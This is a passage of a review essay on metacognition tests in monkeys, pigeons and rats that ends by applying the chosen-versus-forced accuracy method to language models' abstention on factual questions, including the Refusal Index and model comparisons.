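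Crystal and Foote accept that this model explains their own results with rats, and they extend it to Hampton's monkeys. In the monkeys' case, the response that competes with declining depends on a memory trace that fades during the delay. When no sample appears, the most recent trace is from the previous trial and has had a long time to fade, so the monkey declines the test. Crystal and Foote call the memory of the sample a primary representation, and the knowledge that one has forgotten it a secondary representation. They argue that if one fading trace can guide both matching and declining, the gap between chosen and forced accuracy is not evidence of a secondary representation. The fact that the trace is internal is not enough either, because ordinary matching to sample also uses an internal trace and nobody calls it metacognition.

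Hampton, in *Focusing the uncertainty about nonhuman metacognition*, asks whether such a model can work when the animal chooses before it sees the test, as in his 2001 experiment. This is a serious difficulty, because a strong memory of a parrot picture, for example, does not in itself make a tick more attractive. The monkey must somehow have come to touch the tick when its memory is strong. Memory strength then serves as a cue for the choice, and that is already memory monitoring.

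Subias and colleagues report some evidence against competition in the tubes task. Apes and macaques did not look less when the food was more attractive, although better food should have strengthened the urge to reach for a tube immediately. But the animals may enjoy looking at good food, which would hide the effect.

Hampton also asks whether a successful competition model would refute metacognition or explain how it works. For memory monitoring, narrowly defined, it seems such a model would be an explanation, because a monkey that declines the test when its memory falls below a threshold is monitoring its memory by a simple method. The gap between chosen and forced accuracy can't show whether the monkey also has any thought about its memory.

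### Not knowing, and knowing that one does not know

Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it applies here. Being ignorant might be enough to make an animal behave differently, without any state that has the content "I am ignorant". Perner and Dienes, in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, give the example of a meeting. To predict whether you will come, I have to know whether you know about it, but to predict whether I will go, I only have to know that it is taking place. Knowing that I know would add nothing. Likewise, an animal that knows where the food is can go to it, and one that doesn't will explore. It is unclear what the second animal would gain by also knowing that it doesn't know.

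Perner raises a further problem, which Langland-Hassan calls "Perner's Challenge" in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*. An animal might decline a test because it notices that it is unsure or because the test is difficult, just as someone who freezes at the sight of a snake might be responding to their own fear or to the snake. How difficult a test seems depends on the animal's abilities, but responding to difficulty need not mean noticing one's own uncertainty. Whether a room feels hot also depends on the person in it, yet someone who says the room is hot isn't reporting on their own mind. Testing the animal with new stimuli doesn't answer the challenge, because it can find those difficult too.

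Both objections assume that metacognition requires a representation of one's own mental state. Perner and Dienes defend this assumption by arguing that if monitoring and control were enough, reaching for a cup would count as metacognition, since the brain predicts where the hand should be, compares this with where it is, and corrects any error. A cat judging whether it can jump across a gap would also count.

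### Declining as a judgment of risk

The philosopher Peter Carruthers shares this premise. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he describes how a monkey could pass the decline test without representing its own mind, though he doesn't think simple learned associations explain the results. The monkey keeps an image of the sample in mind, or searches its memory for one, and follows a rule about the screen, such as "take the test only if *that* was on the screen". A person using this rule might say "I took the test if I could remember", but for Carruthers the rule itself doesn't require the concept of remembering.

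For difficult perceptual tests, he suggests that the animal imagines responding, expects to fail, and has a bad feeling about it. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, develop this into an account based on risk. People often decide by imagining an action and its likely outcome, then reacting emotionally. Psychologists don't think that judging risk this way requires metacognition, so Carruthers and Williams see no reason to think it does in monkeys. They also argue that if metacognition had evolved in early primates, humans should be much better at it than they are. They admit that an ability can persist without improving, so this argument is weaker.

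Carruthers and Williams cite experiments with capuchin monkeys, which rarely declined a trial when they had to choose between two answers. When the experimenters gave them six, the capuchins began to decline the trials they were likely to get wrong. A guess succeeds half the time with two answers and less than a fifth of the time with six, so Carruthers and Williams conclude that capuchins are less sensitive to risk than macaques. This helps to explain why the capuchins failed the earlier test, but it doesn't show how they judge their chances. By the reward calculation, any animal that can estimate its chance of success has more reason to decline when a guess is likely to fail, whether it bases that estimate on the test or on its own state of mind.

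Carruthers also predicted that people who have difficulty representing mental states would decline sensibly but be poor at judging how sure they are. Nicholson and colleagues (2019) tested this with autistic and non-autistic adults, who did a task modelled on the animal experiments and another in which they reported their confidence. The autistic group did as well as the others on the first task but worse on the second. In both groups, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated.

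This is good evidence that people can decline the right tests without being able to report their confidence. It is weaker evidence that declining involves no monitoring, because people could have two separate abilities. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge this possibility but see little reason to believe it. Defenders of animal metacognition hold a very similar view.

### Monitoring without a concept of memory

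Proust distinguishes conceptual metacognition, which uses ideas such as knowledge and belief, from procedural metacognition, which does not. She defines metacognition as a set of abilities for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity. One can do this, she argues, by using features of the activity itself, such as how quickly an answer comes or how many alternatives come to mind. These features produce feelings of confidence or doubt, and with experience of success and failure, those feelings come to predict whether one will succeed. A monkey could therefore feel doubtful and decline a memory test without having a concept of memory.

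She answers the worry about reaching and jumping by narrowing the definition of procedural metacognition. It must concern an activity whose goal is information, such as remembering, and must produce conscious feelings that the animal can act on or ignore. An automatic correction of the hand meets neither condition, and an animal about to jump wants to know whether it can jump, not whether it knows enough to. These limits keep metacognition from covering all behaviour, but they make conscious feeling part of the definition, and the gap between chosen and forced accuracy is not evidence of conscious feeling. Hampton's functional approach avoids that commitment because it depends only on what controls the choice.

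Proust also cites evidence that animals do more than react to difficult stimuli. In an experiment by Kepecs and Mainen, rats classified mixtures of smells and then waited for a reward or started again. Rats could classify the same mixture correctly on one trial and wrongly on another, and they were more willing to wait when they were right. A fixed level of difficulty in each mixture therefore can't explain the difference, though the rat's impression of the smell may simply have been clearer on some trials than on others.

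In another of Proust's examples, infants aged 12 and 18 months searched longer for a hidden toy when they had pointed to the right box. She argues that memory strength could explain only an effect of delay. This seems hasty, because memories can differ in strength after the same delay, and stronger ones would lead to both more right answers and longer searches.

Brain studies are further evidence against the idea that a memory trace alone explains both a monkey's answer and its judgment about that answer. Subias and colleagues cite studies of monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, whose judgments about their memory or perception no longer matched what they remembered or perceived. They behaved as if they did not know things that they did know. If the same trace guides both the answer and the judgment, some further process must use it for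 the judgment, and that process can fail separately. This supports procedural metacognition, but the further process need not involve a concept of memory, so Perner and Carruthers could accept the finding and still not call it "metacognition".

Langland-Hassan proposes a way to reconcile the two sides. He grants that the animal may be judging only that a test is difficult. People could use the same judgment to learn about their own minds, he points out, by following the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". A monkey could judge that a test is difficult without being able to conclude that it does not know the answer, because that conclusion requires a concept of knowledge. He adds that one must judge the difficulty by trying to answer the question oneself, not by some objective standard. A monkey that declined every test after a long delay would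 not meet this condition.

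## Later monkey experiments and the timing of the choice

Inman and Shettleworth's 1999 article, which proposed the chosen-forced gap as a standard of evidence, also reported an experiment with pigeons. Iwasaki, Kuroshima and Fujita (2019) describe the experiment in *Pigeons Show Metamemory by Requesting Reduced Working Memory Loads*. Each pigeon pecked a sample, waited, and then tried to pick it out from three stimuli. A correct choice earned six pellets, a mistake led to a time-out and no food, and declining always earned three pellets. The birds were less accurate after longer delays. They often declined after these delays if they could do so with the three stimuli in front of them, but not if they had to decide before the stimuli appeared.

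They got less food as a result. A bird with no memory of the sample would pick it by luck a third of the time, earning an average of two pellets, when it could have had three by declining the test. One extra pellet may be a weak incentive, so Sutton and Shettleworth (2008) first checked that their rewards mattered to the birds. Their pigeons preferred a gamble on twelve pellets to a sure five when the odds were good, but not when they were poor. With those rewards, a pigeon that cares only about food should decline the test whenever its chance of success is below 5/12, or about 42%. The birds still failed to avoid tests after long delays when they had to choose in advance.

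A choice to take or decline a test is prospective if the animal makes it before the test images appear, and concurrent if it makes it while they are in view. A concurrent choice can be influenced by response competition and by cues such as the animal's own hesitation. Hampton's 2001 experiment avoided this by having the monkeys choose before they saw the images. But an animal may also learn something about its memory from seeing the images, just as a person who can't recall a name may recognise it on a list. An animal that used this information to choose would be monitoring its memory.

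The distinction matters for the monkey literature too, because most of the studies that Subias and colleagues review used concurrent choices.

### Is it the bird or the task?

Iwasaki and colleagues mention two kinds of birds that declined memory tests more often after long delays, even when they had to choose in advance: pigeons, after prolonged training, and large-billed crows. Both might have based their choice on the length of the wait.

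Iwasaki and colleagues suspect that matching to sample is too demanding for pigeons. The sample changes on every trial, and keeping the latest one apart from the earlier ones may leave the bird little capacity for checking its own memory. They therefore used a less demanding task, in which four pigeons pecked three items in an order that stayed the same from trial to trial. A coloured key showed whether the next list was familiar or new. Before seeing the items, the bird could choose a version with hints, in which correct answers earned food less reliably. Two of the four pigeons chose hints more often before new lists, one of them from the earliest sessions.

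The birds chose before the test, so competition between responses can't explain this result. Iwasaki and colleagues also think it unlikely that the birds had learned a simple rule, since they had never met the coloured keys and the hint option together in training. But anyone who could see the key could have predicted which lists the bird would get wrong. The pigeon was much like Hampton's psychologist, who is sure she can answer a six-year-old's question before she has heard it. The experiment shows that some pigeons ask for help when they are likely to need it, but it is weak evidence that they consult their memory first.

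### Raisins under cups

Templer (2009), in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, tested six rhesus monkeys with food hidden on a tray. Templer and Hampton published this work in 2012. While the monkey watched, an experimenter lifted one of four identical black cups, put two raisins in the well beneath it and replaced the cup. A barrier then hid the tray for 6, 12 or 48 seconds, depending on how well that monkey remembered. When the tray came within reach, the monkey could turn over one cup. On two-thirds of trials it could instead push aside a small green panel, which always covered one raisin. The experimenter wore a darkened face shield in case the monkeys could pick up cues from people, as the horse Clever Hans did.

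The monkeys got 80% of chosen tests right and 61% of forced ones, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The gap was already present in the first session that Templer analysed separately (82% and 67%), when the monkeys had little time to learn from the consequences of taking or declining tests in the mixed sessions.

However, the monkeys found the raisins more easily under the two front cups than under the two back ones, and they declined more often when the raisins were at the back. When Templer analysed front and back cups separately, the gap was not significant for either. The panel was already on the tray while the experimenter hid the food, so a monkey could have decided to decline as soon as it saw the raisins go to the back. An observer watching the experimenter would have known just as well that the test was hard.

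The size of the gap also suggests that location had some effect. In the next experiment, which used the same delays, the monkeys declined 31% of ordinary tests. If they declined as often in this experiment, the gap formula implies that they would have got only about 19% of the declined tests right, which is worse than guessing. A monkey could score that low if it reached for a front cup whenever it had forgotten, because the raisins were more often at the back on the tests it declined.

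Templer then manipulated the monkeys' memory directly. On some trials the barrier stayed up and the experimenter put no raisins under the cups, so there was no location to remember. The monkeys declined 96% of these tests, and the difference from ordinary trials was clear in the first session. Two monkeys declined every one of these tests, so those two can't have learned to decline by taking them and losing.

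In another experiment, Templer mixed each monkey's usual delay with delays of 3 and 96 seconds. Accuracy on forced tests was 92% after 3 seconds, 72% after the usual delay and 29% after 96 seconds, which was little better than guessing. The monkeys declined less than 1% of tests after the shortest delay and 91% after the longest.

Accuracy on the long-delay tests that the monkeys chose to take could show whether they based their choices on more than the length of the wait, but the six monkeys took only 45 of these tests in total. After the long delay, two monkeys did significantly better on chosen tests than on forced ones, but one of the two had chosen only one test. These results are very little evidence that the monkeys could tell a good memory from a bad one after the same long wait.

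### An unusual event that helps

A missing sample and a very long delay are both unusual, so the monkeys might have declined just out of caution. To test this, Templer needed an unusual event that would improve memory. On a third of trials in the last experiment, the experimenter lifted the correct cup a second time to show the monkey the raisins again. The delays were longer than before, up to 144 seconds for one monkey, so that memory had room to improve.

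The monkeys declined 33% of tests after seeing the raisins twice and 56% after seeing them once. All six declined fewer tests after seeing them twice, although one monkey's rates differed by only two percentage points. Accuracy on forced tests also improved, but the improvement was barely significant on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.041). If the monkeys had declined tests out of caution about strange events, they should have declined more after seeing the raisins twice, so the result is good evidence against that explanation.

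Another possible explanation is that seeing real raisins made a monkey keener to gamble on finding them. Seeing them twice would then tempt it more than seeing them once, not seeing them wouldn't tempt it at all, and the temptation might fade during a long delay. This would produce all three of Templer's results without any monitoring. The explanation doesn't apply to Hampton's 2001 experiment, where the sample was a picture, so the two experiments together are more convincing than either alone.

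Templer's discussion of orangutans shows another way timing matters. In an experiment by Suda-King (2008), orangutans saw food go under one of two cups and chose whether to take the test. The experimenter then slid the cups to new positions, and the animal had to follow them. The orangutans gave no evidence of memory monitoring, but much of the test's difficulty came after they had chosen. Even perfect access to its memory would not have let an animal predict that it would lose track of a cup a moment later.

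### Which picture came first?

To monitor its memory of a picture or a place, an animal may need only a simple signal that the memory is there. In 2018, Templer and colleagues tested whether monkeys could also monitor their memory for the order of events. Six monkeys saw five photographs in sequence, drawn from a set of 6,000. Half a second after the last one, two of the five appeared side by side, and the monkey earned two pellets for touching whichever of the two it had seen earlier. The tick and the thumbs-down were on the screen at the same time as the two photographs.

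The task was harder when the two photographs had been close together in the list. The monkeys were most accurate when several other photographs had come between the two, and they declined the test most often when few or none had. Overall, they were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones.

The monkey could not have identified the risky tests from a flag that indicates only that a picture is in memory, because both pictures had been in the list and it had seen both within the last few seconds. It needed some information about how well it remembered their order. An observer who had watched the list could also have predicted the hard tests by counting the pictures between the two. But the monkey could get that count only by remembering the list, because the distance between the pictures was not visible when it chose, whereas Smith's dolphin could hear the pitch of the tone.

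The choice in this experiment was concurrent with the test, although Iwasaki and colleagues include the experiment among those in which monkeys chose before the test. Templer and colleagues therefore had to address the explanations that a concurrent choice allows. They prevented direct competition by making the two photographs unresponsive until the monkey had touched the tick, so a monkey with a strong urge to touch one of the photographs had to accept the test first.

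The monkeys took 1,565 milliseconds on average to decline and 1,367 to accept. A habit of declining whenever they noticed they were being slow can't explain why they avoided the pairs that were close together, because the rate of declining varied with the number of pictures in between, but these times did not vary significantly. Templer and colleagues suggest that monitoring itself makes declining slower, because it takes longer to establish that something is missing from memory than to find it.

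The monkeys might also have succeeded without remembering order. Older memories are usually weaker, so a monkey could pick the picture that seemed less familiar. In an earlier experiment, Templer and Hampton had paired a picture from the list with one the monkey had never seen. The monkeys reliably chose the picture from the list, even though the new one should have seemed less familiar.

Memory strength might still have affected whether the monkeys declined. Templer and colleagues compared pairs from early and late in the list that were equally far apart, and found no reliable difference in how often the monkeys declined. But for pairs with two pictures in between, the result fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.051), and with only six monkeys the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

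### The same monkeys under both timings

To find out how much seeing the test helps, an experimenter has to give the same animals both kinds of choice. Brown and colleagues did this with their eight monkeys, alternating between prospective and concurrent sessions. In the concurrent sessions, as in the order experiment, the images did not respond to touch until the monkey accepted the test.

Monkeys did better on chosen tests than on forced ones under both timings. Brown and colleagues report the effect as *d* = 1.58 for prospective choices and 2.28 for concurrent ones. Here *d* is the average gap between chosen and forced accuracy divided by the standard deviation of that gap across monkeys. A higher *d* can therefore reflect a larger gap or a more uniform one, so the two values alone don't establish that the concurrent gap was larger. A separate test of that difference was significant (*p*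 = 0.004).

Brown and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a different way to avoid a risky test. Eleven monkeys, including the original eight, could either take the test immediately or touch a symbol to see the sample again first. A monkey that monitors its memory should look again when the memory is weak, so it should be likely to pass the tests it takes immediately. In one version, the monkeys had to remember which of four photographs they had seen, and in another, which corner of the screen had held a red dot.

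All the monkeys liked to take another look, so the experimenters had to make it laborious by requiring between 6 and 52 touches, depending on the monkey. Accuracy was again higher on tests the monkeys chose to take immediately than on forced ones, and the difference was again larger when they chose with the test in view (*p* = 0.024).

The order of testing is a weakness of this second experiment. Every monkey did the prospective version before the concurrent one, first with dots and then with photographs, so it had more practice by the time it could see the test. The decline experiment alternated the two kinds of session, so practice during that experiment is an unlikely explanation for its results. But all the monkeys had previously trained on the re-viewing task with concurrent choices, and they may have been more used to choosing that way.

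### Two memory signals

Brown and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing working memory from familiarity. Working memory is what the animal keeps active over a short delay, as when a person repeats a phone number until they have dialled it. Familiarity is a signal that the animal has seen something before. It takes no effort during the delay, but it arises only when the thing reappears.

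During the delay, a monkey can check whether it still has the sample in working memory, and it can use this information in both prospective and concurrent choices. In a concurrent choice, it can also see the four test images, and the sample should look more familiar than the other three. The monkey then has a reason to accept the test if one image stands out and to decline if none does. If it combines both sources of information, it should choose better when the test is in view, as the monkeys did.

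The monkey may instead rely on whichever signal is stronger. Brown and colleagues favour the view that the signals add up, partly because the monkeys took longer over concurrent choices, and weighing two kinds of evidence should take more time than weighing one.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that the extra time may come from the monkey looking on the screen for an image it already has in mind. It would do this before touching the tick in a concurrent choice, and afterwards in a prospective choice. Consistent with this, once the test had begun, monkeys were faster to pick a photograph if they had already seen it while choosing. Timing also had a much smaller effect on the first choice with the red dots, where the monkey has little to look for because it knows in advance which corner to touch. The response times fit a search for a remembered image at least as well as they fit a comparison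 of familiarity.

The dots also raise a problem for the familiarity account. All four corners are always there, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what it would mean for one of them to look familiar. Yet the benefit of seeing the test did not differ significantly between dots and photographs. If the benefit was real in both cases, familiarity can't fully explain it.

Even the photographs were not ideal for testing familiarity, because the same four appeared on every trial. A monkey would have seen all of them within about the last minute, so the sample would be only slightly more familiar than the rest. Brown and colleagues say that familiarity is a weak and noisy signal in this case, and that it should be much more useful if every trial had new images. They suggest changing the number of images next.

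Earlier work on monkeys suggests that this would change which kind of memory they rely on. Basile, in *Recollection and familiarity in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, gave monkeys something else to do during the delay. The distraction made them worse at remembering images from a small set but not images from a large one. This makes sense if a monkey has to keep a small-set image actively in mind, but can wait for a large-set image to reappear and then recognise it.

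### Four images or twelve thousand

Nasrini and colleagues ran the comparison in 2025 with six monkeys, using a set of either four or 12,000 images. With four images, familiarity is nearly useless and the monkey has to rely on working memory. With 12,000, the sample is usually the only image in the test that the monkey has seen recently.

Because forced accuracy affects the size of the gap, Nasrini and colleagues kept forced accuracy in the same range for both sets. For the small set, they adjusted the delay. Monkeys recognize images from the large set well even after long delays, so they also degraded those images with a Photoshop filter, applying it repeatedly if a monkey still did too well. This created a new difference between the sets, so they ran a third condition with four images degraded in the same way.

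Each session also mixed the two timings, with 60 prospective and 60 concurrent trials, and each monkey completed 30 sessions in each condition. That gives 600 forced tests and 1,200 trials with a choice for every combination of monkey, image set and timing.

Their main analysis is a logistic regression that estimates the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of a correct answer on each trial. For a forced test with the small full-colour set and a prospective choice, the estimate is 0.567. Raising *e* to that power gives odds of 1.76 to 1, or an accuracy of 1.76/2.76 = 64%. A chosen test raises the estimate by 0.289 to 0.856, which gives odds of 2.35 to 1 and an accuracy of 70%. Adding the relevant terms in the same way gives all twelve accuracies. The gaps below are in percentage points and come from the unrounded figures.

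| Images | Timing of the choice | Forced | Chosen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, full colour | Prospective | 63.8% | 70.2% | 6.4 |
| Four, full colour | Concurrent | 61.9% | 69.6% | 7.7 |
| Four, degraded | Prospective | 64.2% | 70.3% | 6.0 |
| Four, degraded | Concurrent | 63.1% | 70.6% | 7.5 |
| 12,000, degraded | Prospective | 65.2% | 73.6% | 8.3 |
| 12,000, degraded | Concurrent | 64.2% | 77.7% | 13.6 |

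Monkeys did better on chosen tests in every row. The gap was by far the largest when they chose with the test in view and the images came from the large set. Forced accuracy hardly varied, so the larger gap comes almost entirely from better performance on chosen tests. Degrading the four images made almost no difference, so the poor quality of the large-set images does not by itself explain the larger gap.

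The familiarity account predicts that seeing the test should help most when familiarity can pick out the sample. Consistent with this, the gap grew by about five points with the large set but by little more than one with either small set. Practice alone does not explain the difference, because monkeys that were more used to concurrent choices should have benefited with four images too. Nasrini (2024), in *Metacognition, cognitive effort, and comparisons of avian and primate working memory*, concludes that both working memory and familiarity contribute to monkeys' choices.

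The statistical support for this pattern is moderate. The regression term for the extra benefit of seeing the test with the large set is 0.222, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 0.424 (*p* = 0.031). An initial analysis, which used one score per monkey in each condition, found no significant effect of timing and no significant difference in that effect between image sets. The regression has more statistical power because it uses every trial. But it allows monkeys to differ only in overall accuracy, not in how much they gain from seeing the test, so its *p*-value is a better guide to these six monkeys than to rhesus monkeys in general.

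### Where the two studies disagree

Brown and colleagues found a larger gap for concurrent choices with just four images, but Nasrini and colleagues did not find a reliable difference with theirs. Their estimate is a little over one percentage point, with a confidence interval from a slight disadvantage to a benefit of about four points, so they could have missed a small effect. Unlike Nasrini and colleagues, Brown and colleagues also tested each timing in separate sessions. A monkey that knows it will see the test before every choice may make less effort to remember the sample, or may learn to look at the images more carefully before it decides.

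The prospective choices with the large set are also hard to explain. If monkeys don't need working memory for these images, and familiarity isn't available until the test appears, they should have had little to base their choices on. Yet their gap was 8.3 points, at least as large as with four images. They may have kept the sample in working memory anyway. Basile's distraction experiment suggests that monkeys can recognise large-set images without doing so, but not that they never do. Alternatively, they may have noticed how well they had taken in the sample. A monkey that had barely glanced at the picture, or could barely make it out through the filter, would have had reason to decline before any test appeared.

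The filter may also have affected the concurrent choices. With four images, every test looks much like the last, but with 12,000, some tests happen to show the sample beside images that resemble it, and blurring makes them even harder to tell apart. A monkey can see this only when the test is in view, and it might then decline because the test looks difficult. That would also produce a larger gap for concurrent choices with the large set, but the monkey would be using a cue that any observer could see.

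An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving several monkeys the same samples and tests. If monkeys decline a test because it looks hard, they should tend to decline the same ones, and each monkey's choices should predict the other monkeys' mistakes about as well as they predict its own. If each monkey decides by how familiar the sample looks to it, its choices should predict its own mistakes better than the other monkeys' mistakes.

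## Letting language models abstain, then making them answer

Experimenters can only infer how well a monkey would have done on the tests it declined, but they can go back and make a language model answer the questions it refused. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a two-pass test on this idea in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*.

### Two passes

In the first pass, the model sees ten example questions and then a short factual question. The prompt tells it to reason about the question and give a brief answer, or to return the word UNANSWERED if it is unsure. Another model, GPT-4o mini, grades the answers as right, wrong or not attempted. Answers graded as not attempted also count as refusals.

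In the second pass, the experimenters repeat only the questions that the model refused to answer. They now instruct it in the prompt to always answer, and include examples of it doing so. If it still doesn't answer, the grader marks the reply as wrong.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 42 of them right. It refuses the other 40, and gets 8 of those right when it has to answer.

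| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Answered | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Its chosen accuracy is 42/60, or 70%, and its accuracy on the questions it declined is 8/40, or 20%. Forced accuracy is (42 + 8)/100, or 50%, so the gap between chosen and forced accuracy is 20 points. The general gap formula also gives 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.20. The forced accuracy figure depends on the assumption that the model would have given the same 60 answers without the option to decline.

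### The Refusal Index

The gap depends on how often a model refuses, so it is a poor way to compare models with different refusal rates. Pan and colleagues propose the Refusal Index instead. It is Spearman's rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model will refuse a question and the probability that it will get the question wrong. The index is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

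A single run shows only whether the model refused a question, not how likely it was to refuse. Pan and colleagues therefore assume that each question has two hidden scores, *Z*<sub>R</sub> for the model's inclination to refuse and *Z*<sub>W</sub> for difficulty. Both scores follow a normal distribution, and their correlation is ρ. The model refuses when the first score exceeds a threshold τ<sub>R</sub>, and is wrong when the second exceeds a threshold τ<sub>W</sub>. If *r* is the share of questions refused and μ the share wrong, counting the forced answers, the thresholds are

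τ<sub>R</sub> = Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*) and τ<sub>W</sub> = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the normal curve. In the example, *r* is 0.4 and μ is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.25 and 0. For any value of ρ, they determine the share of questions that should be both refused and wrong:

*p*₁₁ = P(*Z*<sub>R</sub> > τ<sub>R</sub>, *Z*<sub>W</sub> > τ<sub>W</sub>).

The other three cells of the table follow by subtraction from the totals. A program then finds the value of ρ that makes the observed table most likely. If refusals had nothing to do with errors, ρ would be 0 and 20 of the 100 questions would be both refused and wrong. The actual number is 32, which requires a ρ of 0.71. A standard formula converts this to a rank correlation:

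Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2) = 0.69.

Pan and colleagues found that the normal curve fitted better on average than three other assumptions. This is weak support, because a two-by-two table with fixed totals has only one free number, and almost any curve with an adjustable parameter can match it.

The estimate also differs from the definition when a model's behaviour is partly random. A model might refuse half the questions 40% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, and have the same chances of getting them wrong. Ranking the questions by chance of refusal or by chance of error then gives the same order, so by definition the index is 1. But if chance decides each refusal and each error separately, 26% of questions will be both refused and wrong, compared with 25% if refusals and errors were unrelated, and the estimated index will be 0.06. The estimate is closer to measuring how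 well a single refusal predicts a single error, which is probably what a user cares about.

As a check, Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times and measured how well the frequency of refusal separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, this measure correlated with the index at 0.85.

### Sixteen models

The main results come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that are hard even for leading models. Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025, counting one twice because they ran it with and without extended reasoning. The index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so none did as well as the model in the example. The confidence intervals for 15 of the 16 lie above zero. The exception is Gemma-3-12B, whose published interval runs from −0.07 to 0.19. Its score of 0.25 falls outside that interval,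 so the score is best ignored.

Many evaluations report accuracy on attempted questions, which is the same as chosen accuracy. Qwen3-235B scored 59% on this measure and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 58%, but Qwen refused 36% of the questions and Claude refused 85%. Working backwards from the index gives a rough estimate of what each model would have scored on the questions it refused.

| Model | Refused | Chosen accuracy | Declined accuracy (inferred) | Forced accuracy (inferred) | Gap in points (inferred) | Refusal Index |
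|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 15% | 35% | 1 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 36% | 59% | 36% | 51% | 8 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 20% | 25% | 33 | 0.52 |

Qwen could correctly answer about twice as many questions as Claude, but Claude matched Qwen's chosen accuracy by refusing far more of them. Chosen accuracy alone doesn't reveal this difference, and a model can raise its chosen accuracy just by refusing more readily. The gap between chosen and forced accuracy can mislead when a model rarely refuses. GPT-4.1's gap is tiny because it hardly ever refused, although its few refusals were not random.

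To see whether caution also affects the index, Pan and colleagues wrote four versions of the first-pass prompt. The boldest had no refusals among its ten examples and the most cautious had six. For five models, they report the standard deviation of each measure across the four prompts, divided by its mean. This was 0.39 for the refusal rate, 0.19 for chosen accuracy and 0.09 for the index. The index was less stable for some models than for others, and Gemma's moved by 42% of its average between the extremes. But for most of the models, more cautious prompts led to more refusals without making the models much better at choosing which questions to refuse. The extra touches in the monkey experiments served the same purpose as varying the prompts.

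### Families and context

A model's accuracy on SimpleQA explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. The model's developer mattered more. The Claude models and all but one of the Qwen models scored higher than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that training data and methods matter more than size. That is plausible, but most of these families have only two models in the sample. The ranking of models also changed a good deal between question sets and prompts. Agreement between rankings was 0.47, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random rankings score about 0.25.

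Five open models answered questions from four more datasets. One of these, PreciseWikiQA, contains questions drawn from Wikipedia that the models must answer from what they learned in training. The average index on it was 0.48. In the other three, the prompt includes a passage that the model is supposed to use. Misleading passages, such as one supporting the claim that water freezes at 100°C, did not lower the index, which averaged 0.56. But these questions were multiple-choice, so the result is only roughly comparable with the one for PreciseWikiQA.

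The models did much worse when the passages contradicted each other (0.24) or lacked the answer (0.32). Such questions have no correct answer to grade, so Pan and colleagues mixed them in equal numbers with questions from PreciseWikiQA. A model could have scored well by refusing the unanswerable half, much as monkeys decline tests on no-sample trials, but most models did not do this reliably. Mistral-Large was an exception, scoring 0.52 when the answer was missing and only 0.38 when the passage was misleading.

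### Does the second prompt change the answers?

The two passes use different instructions and examples, which could affect accuracy as well as willingness to answer. Suppose the model in the worked example would have got 10 of its 40 refused questions right under the first prompt, but the second prompt made it get two of those 10 wrong. The true gap would then be 18 points, not 20. Because the experimenters reuse the first-pass answers, the second prompt can lower accuracy only on the refused questions, and any such drop makes the model look better at choosing which questions to refuse than it was.

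Pan and colleagues respond that when a model answered a question under two of their prompts, the answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. This is stronger evidence for GPT-4.1 than for Gemma. GPT-4.1 got 36% of its attempts right, and two unrelated sets of answers with that accuracy would agree in this way only 54% of the time. Gemma got 6% right, and unrelated answers would agree 89% of the time because nearly all of them are wrong. The comparison also leaves out the questions that matter most, the refused ones, because they have no first-pass answer to compare.

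The grading could also bias the results. A vague reply counts as a refusal in the first pass and as an error in the second. If a model gave vague replies in both passes to questions it could answer, its refusals would appear well judged. Pan and colleagues say most models rarely refuse in the second pass, so the effect is probably small.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether small open models declined more correct answers than they would have if they had followed their own estimates of being right. On average they did, by 0.068 correct answers per abstention. But some answers changed between prompts, and two ways of allowing for this gave 0.013 and 0.148, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

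### Forcing every question

One way around the problem is to force the model to answer every question, and then see which ones it declines when it has the option. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, did this with six models on nine hard tasks. In the forced condition, the model had to answer. In the baseline condition, they added to the prompt that answering and abstaining were both valid, and that the model could abstain by writing ABSTAIN. They offered no reward for either.

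The chosen accuracies seem to be calculated from the grades in the forced condition. GPT-5.2 mini, for example, never abstained on a task about emotions, and its accuracy was exactly 66.0% under all six sets of instructions. If the grades were reused, the gap between chosen and forced accuracy can only come from which questions the model chose to answer, because its answers are the same in both scores.

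The clearest results come from the factual questions, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues took from the AA-Omniscience benchmark. The last column can be calculated from the others with the gap formula.

| Model | Abstained | Forced accuracy | Chosen accuracy | Gap in points | Declined accuracy (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 53.2% | 22.3% | 43.6% | 21.3 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.2% | 21.7% | 43.8% | 22.1 | 4% |
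| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.8% | 21.8% | 35.6% | 13.8 | 7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.1% | 14.2% | 18.0% | 3.8 | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 1.2 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 0.5 | too few to say |

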